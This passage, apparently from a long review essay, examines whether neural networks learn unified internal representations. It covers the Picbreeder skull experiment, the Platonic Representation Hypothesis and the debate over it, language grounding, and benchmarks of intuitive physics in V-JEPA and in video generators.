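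They expect the difference to matter for generalisation and later learning. If a network's grasp of a principle is split into pieces, each tied to the context where the network learned it, the network may fail to apply the principle where examples are scarce. If it does arithmetic one way for calculus and another way for physics, learning a better method in calculus will not improve its physics. Both would be failures of understanding in the sense of transfer.

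### Why the bred network is better organised

The trained network might be just as orderly but store its features as mixtures of neurons, in which case looking at single neurons would hide the order. Kumar and colleagues tested this by recombining the neurons' activity and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull image still lost its shape, while the bred network's still varied in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images.

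The comparison does favour Picbreeder in another way. Visitors chose among images that came from small random changes to a parent network. They would have abandoned a network whose offspring were mostly rubbish, so many generations of selection favoured networks that respond sensibly to small changes. The weight test measures nearly the same property. The conventional training did not reward it, so it is not surprising that the trained network lacks it.

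The order of learning may also matter. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared by chance between steps 20 and 36, and a face-like pattern came before anything that resembled a skull. Later features could build on the symmetry. Gradient descent optimized for the finished picture from the start, and the network learned the two halves separately. An earlier experiment suggests that the fixed target contributes more to this problem than gradient descent itself does. When researchers ran Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm with existing Picbreeder images as targets, the resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals.

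### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues compare the whole skull to a language model's overall behaviour. Each pixel stands for one input and the model's response to it, so a perfect skull corresponds to a model that answers every question correctly. The analogy shows that a model can perform perfectly with messy internal representations, but it gives little idea of how messy they are in a real language model.

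The skull network was under little pressure to learn symmetry. Its training covered every pixel, so it was never tested on a new case, and one picture is too little evidence that skulls in general are symmetric. A language model is trained on the same principles in many different settings, so it has the pressure to compress that the skull network lacked. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on two skulls, or eight, or trillions, might at some point switch to a unified representation. They have not run that experiment, which would be the most direct test of whether scale fixes the problem.

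They looked for symptoms in language models instead. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but each time gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence, and could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

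These models are now old, and such lists of errors go out of date quickly. When an error disappears, the new model may have acquired a general method for adding, or it may have learned more special cases. Kumar and colleagues say that we cannot tell which has happened from behaviour alone. They are right, but this makes their hypothesis hard to refute by observing behaviour, since they can treat failures as evidence of the underlying problem and say that successes hide it.

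Evidence from inside models is better. Kumar and colleagues cite work on an Othello network that had many narrow rules, including one that applied only just after a move to a particular square. They also cite a study of Claude that found it adds 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the answer. But people both estimate and calculate sums too, so using two methods is not in itself a defect. The test is whether the methods work together on unfamiliar problems.

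The hypothesis does make one risky prediction, that models will be clumsy at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little text to learn from. The AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026 count against a strong version of that prediction. If the models that produced them have fractured representations, this did not prevent original work in at least one field.

### A case where representations improved smoothly

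*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) studied a task in which the ideal internal representation is known. A hidden process moves at random between three states and emits the letter A, B or C at each step. The network receives only the letters and must predict the next one. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, and these three probabilities are its belief about the hidden state. The belief might start at a third for each state, shift to 80%, 10% and 10% after one letter, and change again with every further letter.

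Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 small transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, for 10 million steps on freshly generated sequences, and throughout training used a simple weighted sum of each network's last-layer activations to estimate the ideal belief. The error in these estimates fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, and the networks' predictions improved in a similar way. Conventional gradient descent towards a fixed objective therefore produced an increasingly accurate internal representation of the hidden process.

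Farrugia-Roberts trained one network for 100 million steps, and the readout error stopped falling at some point after the first 30 million, then rose and seemed to level off. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the ideal belief exactly, so this one may have come closest to the ideal on its way to a nearby approximation. The experiment varied only the length of training, not the size of the network. Representation and performance improved together, but the experiment does not show that one caused the other.

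The result is easy to reconcile with the skull, because predicting the letters very well requires tracking the hidden state, while a network can draw a perfect skull without representing its symmetry. Gradient descent may be good at finding structure that a task requires but have no tendency to find structure that is optional. That would also fit the Othello networks, which represented the board most robustly where it affected the legal moves.

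The readout also could not have detected the fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe. It shows that the correct belief is present in the last layer, but not whether the network computes it with one mechanism for all sequences or a different one for each kind of sequence.

### The claim that models converge on one reality

Nobody knows what the ideal representation looks like for most of what a large model learns, but researchers can still compare models with each other. If networks with different designs and data all learn the same representation, that may be because they are all representing the same world.

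In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that internal representations do improve as models grow. A photograph of a harbour and a sentence about it both come from the same scene, so an image model and a text model could each recover something about that scene. They reported that as the two kinds of model grow, they become more alike in which items they represent as similar. They conjectured that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato, who held that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. If they are right, scale matters more than the choice of data. Some advocates of training on text alone have cited the hypothesis to support their position.

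Two networks have no common coordinates, so one cannot simply compare their internal numbers. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found the ten items closest to each one according to each model. For item $i$, let $\mathcal N^a_k(i)$ and $\mathcal N^b_k(i)$ be the sets of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the two models. The item's score is

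$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal N^a_k(i) \cap \mathcal N^b_k(i)|}{k}$$

and the mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items.

Suppose item 1 is a fishing boat, and the models choose these ten neighbours from the numbered collection:

| Model | Ten nearest neighbours of item 1 |
|---|---|
| Vision | 12, **48**, 77, **130**, 251, **399**, 402, 640, 815, 990 |
| Language | **48**, 95, **130**, 222, 317, **399**, 508, 633, 871, 1,003 |

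Three neighbours appear in both lists, so item 1 scores 3/10 = 0.3. If three other items have one, none and one neighbour in common, they score 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the average over the four items is 0.125. Two unrelated models would share a few neighbours by chance. Each neighbour in one list has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being in the other, so their expected score is about 0.01.

### The same test with 15 million items

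Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with much larger collections. With 1,024 items, their vision and language models scored 0.135, meaning they shared an average of 1.35 of every ten neighbours. When the researchers searched for the same items' neighbours among 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 items. This is still far above chance, which is below one in a million, but models with the same representation would share nearly all neighbours, however large the collection.

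In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. If the collection contains only a few cars, both models will match a car to those few. In a large collection, the vision model can match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same make, so the two models pick different neighbours even though both choices are reasonable.

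Koepke and colleagues also tried setting the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, which is about ten out of 1,024 items and 150,000 out of 15 million. This score stayed stable as the collection grew, so the models do agree on broad categories. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so it also measured agreement on broad categories.

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Similar models therefore reproduce the same fine detail, so it is not random noise, but language models and vision models arrange it differently.

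The reported effect of scale also weakened. With a million items and ten neighbours, stronger language models no longer agreed better with vision models, although they did when the researchers used 1% of the items. Even in the original small test, the trend seems to have stopped with newer models. A straight line fitted to older models' scores on reasoning and knowledge tests predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. The researchers compared the newer models only with existing vision models, so the trend might return with larger vision models.

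Short captions could be another cause of disagreement, because they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

In this test they also compared how the models rank the distances between all pairs of photographs. Models of text and images agreed only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. Within single categories the figure was 77–85%. For category averages the correlation was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 between the two least similar vision models. By this measure, the models agree about as well on detail within a category as on how the categories relate. "Coarse agreement without fine agreement" summarises the neighbour scores well, but these figures less well.

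### How much of the fall comes from the measure?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that at least part of the fall comes from the score itself. The ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer to the starting item than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so the larger test asks about finer distinctions. In their own experiment, the typical score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The fall was much slower for models of the same kind:

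| Pair of models | Typical effect of doubling the collection |
|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | score × 0.67 |
| Two vision models | score × 0.86 |
| Two language models that differ only in their random starting point | score × 0.99 |
| Unrelated models | score × 0.50 |

As the data grow, the test becomes stricter but the models' representations stay the same, so the result doesn't show that agreement between them vanishes. The main finding of Koepke and colleagues still stands, because models of the same kind do much better on the stricter test.

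A related dispute concerns measures that compare the whole arrangement of items rather than close neighbours. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that one popular measure, centred kernel alignment, gives wider networks higher scores even on unrelated data. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The team corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs of images and captions to see how high the score could get by chance. After the correction, the correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

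Shi and colleagues reply that correcting the best match between layers can remove a real trend. When they chose the layers in advance, the whole-arrangement measure still rose with model size in all four families of language models they tested. But they also found that using a different standard method to prepare the internal numbers could turn a rising trend into a falling one for both measures. Because the trend is so sensitive to technical choices, it is weak evidence for or against any claim about reality.

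### Directions between items

Two maps of a city may place the station at different points on the page and still agree on the direction from the station to the cathedral. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, use this comparison to argue that earlier tests looked for the wrong kind of agreement. They rotated one model's representations to fit another's as well as possible, and then compared the direction from item $i$ to item $j$ in the two models:

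$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two models' representations after the rotation. The value is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Across 44 models, the directions between items agreed more from one model to another than the items' positions did. Between a vision model and a language model, agreement averaged 0.31 for directions and 0.19 for positions. For concepts such as "dog" and "cat", each represented by the average of many examples, it averaged 0.49 for directions and 0.25 for positions. Untrained networks scored near zero on directions, so the agreement comes from learning.

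Agreement across the two kinds of model is still modest, at 0.49, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Two language models agreed far more closely on concepts, at 0.91, or about 24 degrees. Directions agree better than positions partly because a constant offset between two models lowers their agreement on positions but cancels out of directions. Two items picked at random will usually belong to different categories, so this test may mostly detect the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues already accept. Shang and colleagues did not compute neighbour scores or test the largest current models.

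*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) offers stronger evidence, because its experiment changed a model's output. For each word, Murphy and Brostow found the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation that maps these directions from a language model trained only on text to a model that answers questions about pictures, leaving out "dog" and "elephant". They used the rotation to carry the difference between those two words' directions into the second model. When they added it to that model's internal representation of a dog photograph, the model answered "elephant".

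That model had learned from pictures and text together, which might explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with image classifiers that had never processed text. A rotated word direction usually raised the score of the right category above almost all the others, even for categories left out of the fitting. Human concepts still entered the classifiers through the categories people chose and the labels they gave the training pictures. The effect of scale was again limited, with agreement between language models rising with size up to about one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and then levelling off.

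The training objective may affect representations more than model size does. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation. Their proof concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict a representation of the missing input rather than the raw input. They report better alignment with JEPAs than with language models of 70 billion parameters, and suggest that language models align only partially with vision models because their objective does not guarantee alignment.

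### What convergence would show about understanding

If future models of text and images had identical internal representations, something common to their training would have to explain the match, but it might not be the structure of the world. For example, two networks trained on perfect orbits could learn the same way of continuing ellipses without either representing gravity.

The models' shared design may also explain their similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks resembled each other more than trained ones did. Among the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the early processing of the input and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Models can therefore represent a question similarly yet fail to answer it. The finding about untrained networks contrasts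 with the near-zero scores that Shang and colleagues found for directions, so whether design explains the similarity depends on how one measures it.

It can also be unclear what a shared pattern represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "dogs or badly lit horses". Correlation cannot determine which, even if a second model shows the same correlation. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on the state's function, meaning what later parts of the system do with it and how that contributes to success or failure at a task.

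The elephant experiment partly meets this demand, since it shows that a shared direction affects the answer in both models. But it tests only which object a model names, and a model could name elephants correctly without being able to predict what would happen if one walked into a fence.

Lasting differences between models' representations would not show a lack of understanding either. A botanist might group a tomato with nightshade and a cook might group it with peppers and onions, though both know a lot about tomatoes. Models of text and images may likewise organise the same facts for different purposes. Comparing their representations cannot show whether either model can use those facts in a new task, so researchers would need a test of transfer, such as the inductive bias probe.

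## Adding sight and video

Text describes the world but gives a reader no direct contact with it. Some researchers argue that however much text a system learns from, it needs sight or other senses to understand what words are about. Developers have since trained many models on pictures and video, so researchers can now test what the extra senses contribute.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

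Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at spotting patterns and in time can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

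The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that this is a great idea, because B used to answer such news that way. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with any objects, so it can't work out useful advice.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, and that intent is usually about something outside language. The octopus receives only the expressions. They conclude that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn meaning, however many it receives.

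The story depends heavily on which messages the cable carries. Two islanders may never have discussed bears, but a language model's training text includes survival manuals and reports of bear attacks, and a current assistant would give A sensible advice. Bender and Koller could answer that repeating good advice is not understanding it. That may be right, but then the bear example no longer shows a difference in behaviour, and the argument depends on how they define meaning.

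The best reply questions the definition. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that much of a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to other concepts. Nobody can point at a mortgage, for example, but people understand the word through its connections with loans, houses, banks and missed payments, and a network could learn those connections from text. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the training data cannot show whether a system grasps meaning, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Their argument is strong for concepts like mortgages but weaker for sensory ones, such as the colour of rust or the feel of a wet rope.

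### What text teaches about seeing

If text already gives a model the relations among visual concepts, the right text should make it easier to teach the model to use pictures. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, tested which kinds of text do this. They pretrained models on different mixes of text, without images. Most of the models had 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 30 billion tokens. They then attached a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into numbers, to each model and trained the combined system on a million captioned images and 3.5 million further examples, about 2 million of which included pictures. They scored the systems on 16 tests that involve pictures. In the main comparisons, the systems had all seen the same images, so the differences in scores came from the text.

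Text that describes visible things helped, but a small amount was enough. Text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept helping until it made up about three quarters of the mix. In one search, the best blend, with about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, averaged 32.7% on the tests, and the worst averaged 30.7%. In a larger trial, two models with 7 billion parameters learned from a trillion tokens each, and the one with more reasoning text scored 38.6% and the other 37.3%. These gaps are small and the researchers used a single random seed, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact proportions.

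Han and colleagues also had the systems explain their answers about pictures, and used another language model to judge the explanations. As the share of code-reasoning text rose from 0 to 100%, the share of logically sound explanations rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, and their average length rose from about 8 words to 53. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning learned from text carries over to pictures. The evidence is modest because over 90% of the explanations were still unsound. The researchers also accept that some of the extra length may be a style picked up from code.

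Recognising what is in a picture, or reading the small print on a chart, depended more on the vision encoder and the training on images. Scores on these tasks fell most when the researchers removed the training examples for perception. Training on text seems to prepare a model to reason about what a picture contains, but helps it much less to recognise those contents.

### What pictures add to a language model

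In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (October 2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested the opposite direction, whether learning from pictures improves what a model knows about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell. They wrote 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a situation. One is whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

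The most useful comparison is between language models and the vision-language models that developers built on top of them:

| Text-only model | Score | Model with vision added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 63.9% |

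The average gain was 2.3 percentage points. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, while graduate students scored 86%. Yang and colleagues conclude that vision gave no clear advantage, but all four pairs improved, so it would be fairer to say that vision helped a little. Even that may overstate vision's effect, because developers often add text dialogues to the image training.

A second test counted how often the models represented a word such as "small" as closer to its synonym "little" than to its opposite "big". BERT, a text-only model from 2018, did best overall at 72%. CLIP, which learned from the start by matching pictures to captions, did best on visual words, with 75% to BERT's 70%, but did worse than BERT on words for the other senses, with 65% to 75%. Pictures may therefore help a model more when it learns from them from the start than when they are added later, though a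 single model is weak evidence for this.

The models had the most trouble with spatial questions, such as which way a 7 points after a 45-degree turn. Further training on similar questions raised GPT-4o mini's score from 58% to 79%, but it averaged 67% on the three spatial categories, compared with 91% for people. Captions on still photographs rarely describe how an object would look if rotated, so training on captioned photographs provides little information about rotation.

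Yang and colleagues also point to research on people born blind, who learn a good deal about the shape, texture and size of things through language and inference. But one study found that they had real difficulty sorting animals by colour. They can also touch and hear, which a text-only model cannot, so the comparison shows only that language conveys some visual facts better than others. The models Yang and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The scores are therefore out of date, but the matched pairs still show how little that method of adding pictures changed.

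### Learning by predicting hidden parts of a video

Unlike captioned photographs, video shows objects moving, disappearing behind other objects and coming back. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, tested whether a network can learn basic physics from watching video. The network, V-JEPA, is the video version of the JEPA design.

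The training algorithm hides part of a video, usually a large block of the picture for the whole length of the clip. An encoder turns the visible part into an internal representation. A second network, the predictor, uses this to predict the representation of the hidden part. Training reduces the error

$$\big\lVert\, p(f(V_{\text{seen}})) - \bar f(V_{\text{hidden}})\,\big\rVert_1$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $p$ is the predictor, and the bars with the subscript 1 mean that the differences count by their absolute size. The target comes from $\bar f$, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights. This slow-moving copy helps to prevent a useless solution in which the encoder gives every video the same representation and the predictor is always right.

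A network that predicts pixels has to predict every detail, including how each leaf on a tree will flutter. V-JEPA predicts only a representation, so its encoder can leave out unpredictable details and keep details that matter later, such as where an object is.

The researchers tested V-JEPA on physics with a method psychologists use to study infants. Psychologists show babies two scenes that differ in one respect. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both scenes but comes out the other side in only one. If babies look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing. For V-JEPA, the researchers measured prediction error instead of looking time. The network receives the first few frames of a video and predicts the representation of the next ones. Its "surprise" is the distance between that prediction and the representation of the actual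 frames. The network gets a pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible video, so chance is 50%.

V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, without any training on these tests. A version with only 115 million parameters still scored over 85% on IntPhys, and one trained on only 128 hours of video stayed above 70% on every property in that benchmark. The researchers kept total training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times.

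The average scores conceal large differences between kinds of physics. The table compares a mid-sized V-JEPA with untrained networks of the same design:

| Property | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects go on existing when hidden | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
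| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Objects go on existing when hidden | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Training did not significantly improve the network's performance on collisions, constancy of colour or solidity, the rule that one object cannot pass through another. It helped with gravity in GRASP but not in InfLevel. The network has learned something narrower than physics, since it detects a vanished ball but not a ball passing through a wall. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions are rare in the training videos, and that the network's memory of three or four seconds is too short for some of the tests.

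The researchers also found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and another vision-language model did only slightly better than untrained networks. That comparison is uneven, because they scored those models on written answers about which of two videos was impossible, but scored V-JEPA on its prediction error. A network that predicts pixels was a fairer comparison, because the researchers could measure its prediction error too. It also scored close to chance, though it had learned from different videos. For every system, the researchers picked the context length that gave the best result on each property, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

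Some psychologists hold that infants are born with core knowledge of objects and space. The results show that a network can learn part of this knowledge without anyone building it in. But its designers chose to make it predict representations rather than pixels, and if they are right, that choice mattered more than the network's size.

### A child's view and a harder test

V-JEPA learned from online videos, mostly tutorials and clips of people doing activities, which are quite different from what an infant sees. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (December 2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. They tested it on IntPhys2, a newer benchmark with moving shadows, natural obstacles and, in some videos, a moving camera. Their model scored 50%, exactly chance.

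People score about 96% on IntPhys2. V-JEPA 2, a later version trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%, and a pixel-predicting network trained on the children's videos scored 53%. The model that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of video scored 54%, although it had scored above 70% on every property in the older benchmark.

Every model scored near chance, so the experiment cannot show whether a child's view is better or worse training material than online videos. Training on about 3,700 times as much video made no visible difference on this test. V-JEPA had done well on IntPhys, so its failure here must come from the harder scenes. Its physical knowledge seems to work in short, clean scenes but fail when light, viewpoint and obstacles vary as they do in ordinary life.

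The researchers also plotted surprise frame by frame for two example pairs, and the curves for the possible and impossible videos were almost the same. When the two averages are that close, a little noise determines which is higher.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that 472 hours is far less than a child sees. An infant awake for ten hours a day has spent over 3,600 hours seeing by its first birthday, and by then infants reliably expect hidden objects to still exist. V-JEPA also learned only from pictures, without sound, touch or the child's own movements, any of which might matter.

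### Testing the physics of generated video

Unlike V-JEPA, video generators can produce images of what they predict, and companies increasingly present them as world models that could help robots plan. Their videos often look convincing, so researchers need to measure whether the motion obeys physical laws. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, tests this with 40 tasks, from pendulums and mirrors to melting ice. Each task was designed so that a law can be checked from the picture alone.

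One task is a ball thrown at 45 degrees. With launch speed $v$, angle $\theta$ and gravity $g$, and no air resistance, the ball's greatest height $H$ and its range $R$ are

$$H = \frac{v^2\sin^2\theta}{2g}, \qquad R = \frac{2v^2\sin\theta\cos\theta}{g}, \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac{\tan\theta}{4}$$

At 45 degrees, $\tan\theta$ is 1, so the ball's maximum height should be a quarter of its range. This ratio doesn't depend on speed, gravity or the scale of the picture, so software can track the ball and measure both distances in pixels. A ball that rises 300 pixels and lands 800 pixels away has a ratio of 0.375 instead of 0.25, and the score falls as that error grows.

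The researchers gave eight video generators the same opening picture and instructions for each task and collected four videos per task, 1,280 in total. A vision-language model first rated whether each video was coherent enough to measure. That rating makes up 15% of the final score and the physics score makes up 85%, so a perfectly coherent video with entirely wrong physics gets 15 out of 100. If the coherence rating is below 80, the physics score is zero.

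The best generator, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76 out of 100. MiniMax-H3 came second with 54.89, and the weakest, CogVideoX1.5, scored 18.81. The averages again cover very different results:

| Task | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Water settles at one level in connected vessels | 99.01 | 93.09 |
| Light reflects off a mirror | 96.15 | 0.00 |
| Projectile motion | 39.01 | 0.00 |
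| Free fall | 34.54 | 18.03 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | 15.00 | 0.00 |

Every free-fall video was coherent enough to pass the first check, yet the models averaged only 26.6 on that task. The balls fell smoothly but did not speed up as falling objects do. The models probably did well on the vessels because the correct answer is a still scene that looks the same in many photographs. No model got any credit for the physics of the stone in the ice, where copying the usual look of melting ice gives the wrong answer. The water level should drop when the ice melts, because the stone displaces its own weight in water while the ice keeps it afloat, but only its own volume after it sinks.

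Gao and colleagues checked their software on 480 animations with correct physics. These scored 97.5 on average, so measurement failures alone don't explain the low scores. Small differences between models are less informative, because the software and people agreed 52% of the time when ranking pairs of videos from the same task, though two people agreed with each other only 57% of the time.

The exam also leaves out models from several leading companies, including Google, OpenAI, Runway and Kuaishou, the maker of Kling. Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora were among the best-known video generators of 2025. The best score among the eight models tested, 57.76, therefore does not establish a limit on what video generators can do.

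### Do video generators follow causes or appearances?

A video generator could produce a realistic throw because it has seen many throws, without representing what makes the ball come down. Changing the cause is a better test. If gravity is weaker, everything should fall more slowly, even though the scene looks the same at the start.

In November, Li, Zhang and colleagues ran this test on ten video generators (*PhysResponse*, 2026). They used 100 simulated scenes in which household objects slide, collide and fall, and the prompts stated the gravity, friction and starting speed. To find out which gravity a generated video followed, they reran the original scene in a simulator with many gravity values and took the one whose motion matched the video best. On videos from the simulator itself, this method had an error of 3.6%.

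The stated gravity had little effect on the generators' videos. The correlation between stated and measured gravity was 0.77 for the simulator's videos and ranged from −0.13 to 0.16 for the ten generators. A correlation of 1 would mean that a higher stated value always produced a higher measured one. In one case, the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, but the objects in MiniMax-H3's video fell as if it were 11.8, which is higher than Earth's.

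The researchers also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a fast book knocks a can onto a shelf and a slower book doesn't. When the prompt described the expected outcome, the best generator got both scenes in a pair right 42% of the time. With a plainer prompt that omitted the outcome, no generator did better than 12%. The two prompts also differed in style, but the drop suggests that part of the success came from drawing the described outcome rather than predicting it from the speed.

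Pixel comparisons would have missed all this. A "video" that repeated the first frame matched the correct video more closely, pixel by pixel, than any generator's output did, because most of each scene stays still. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about nine openly available generators in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*. When they removed, moved or resized an object or changed its mass, the generators often failed to change the events that depended on it while leaving the rest unchanged. Neither study tested Seedance, which won the physics exam, or any model from Google or OpenAI.

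Li, Zhang and colleagues improved one video generator by training it further on simulated videos with varied gravity, friction and speed. On four kinds of interaction left out of this training, its error fell from 93% to 13–16% for speed and from 140% to 40–69% for gravity. These interactions used familiar objects and the same range of values as the training videos, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

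*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a stronger result. The researchers further trained six video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The generators received the ceiling's movement and had to produce the lamp's. The training rewarded only accurate video, with no term for any physical law. When the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking midway, the best model, Wan, followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

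They also tested whether the generators reproduced a subtle law. A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, about 7% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. Most training videos showed small swings, so this effect accounted for less than 1% of the motion by their measure. Five of the six generators still reproduced the effect after seeing two seconds of a swing. From a single still frame, only Wan did, and two of the others left a lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees. A generator may have learned the law and still fail this test, because a still frame does not show whether the lamp is moving.

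The generators had already learned from large collections of ordinary video. The researchers trained two other networks on the lamp videos alone. These fitted similar videos with about half of Wan's error and also learned the subtle law. But they could not keep the lamp's shape when it started from an unfamiliar angle, and they merged three hanging objects into one. Low error had not made the orbit-predicting networks widely useful either. Here, broad earlier training made the difference, which is good evidence for the defenders of scale.

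### Larger models and hidden stickers

In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained video generators of different sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, from scratch on videos of a Rubik's cube with four stickers on each face. Each generator receives the starting picture and nine moves. Because the camera shows only three of the six faces, the generator has to keep track of stickers that leave the view and return later.

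The generators learned to draw a convincing cube long before they got the colours right. After 1.5 million training videos, the largest model had a lower prediction error than one with 70 million parameters, but it got every visible sticker right in only 4% of the frames checked, compared with 41% for the smaller model. Language models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities when the training data is fixed, but these video models did not. The largest model eventually overtook the smaller one and reached 84%, so scaling worked, but it took a lot of computing power.

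A much smaller network, with 2.8 million parameters, tracked the stickers almost perfectly over 20 moves when it received them as a list of colours instead of a video. So the puzzle itself is easy, and most of the difficulty comes from solving it through pictures. Giving a small video model the correct sticker positions during training raised its accuracy from 31% to 67% with the same number of videos. As with the planets, a hint about which facts matter led to an improvement that would otherwise have required much more data or a larger model.

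### Watching and acting

All of these systems learned by watching. A camera can record that wet streets and open umbrellas go together, but someone who opens an umbrella on a dry day immediately learns that umbrellas don't make streets wet. An observer can't separate a cause from the things that usually accompany it on purpose, and has to wait until they happen to occur apart.

Su and colleagues suspect that children learn physics partly by relating their own movements to what they see, and Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA may need information about actions to master collisions. Neither group tested this. The classic evidence comes from a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement carried the other around in a small basket, so both saw much the same things.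 The kitten that walked learned to guide its paws by sight and to avoid a steep drop. The one in the basket did not learn this until it had moved freely for a few days. The experiment shows that acting matters for using sight to control movement, but it did not test whether acting matters for learning that objects are solid.

The evidence from machines is less direct. Meta trained a version of V-JEPA 2 on under 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, including data on the arms' movements, and could then use it to plan how a robot should pick up and place objects in laboratories the model had not seen. A model that has only watched video cannot do this, because nothing in its training connects a command to a result. But V-JEPA 2 chose none of the actions it learned from. In the experiments with shaken lamps and altered gravity, too, the researchers intervened and the generators learned from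 the results.

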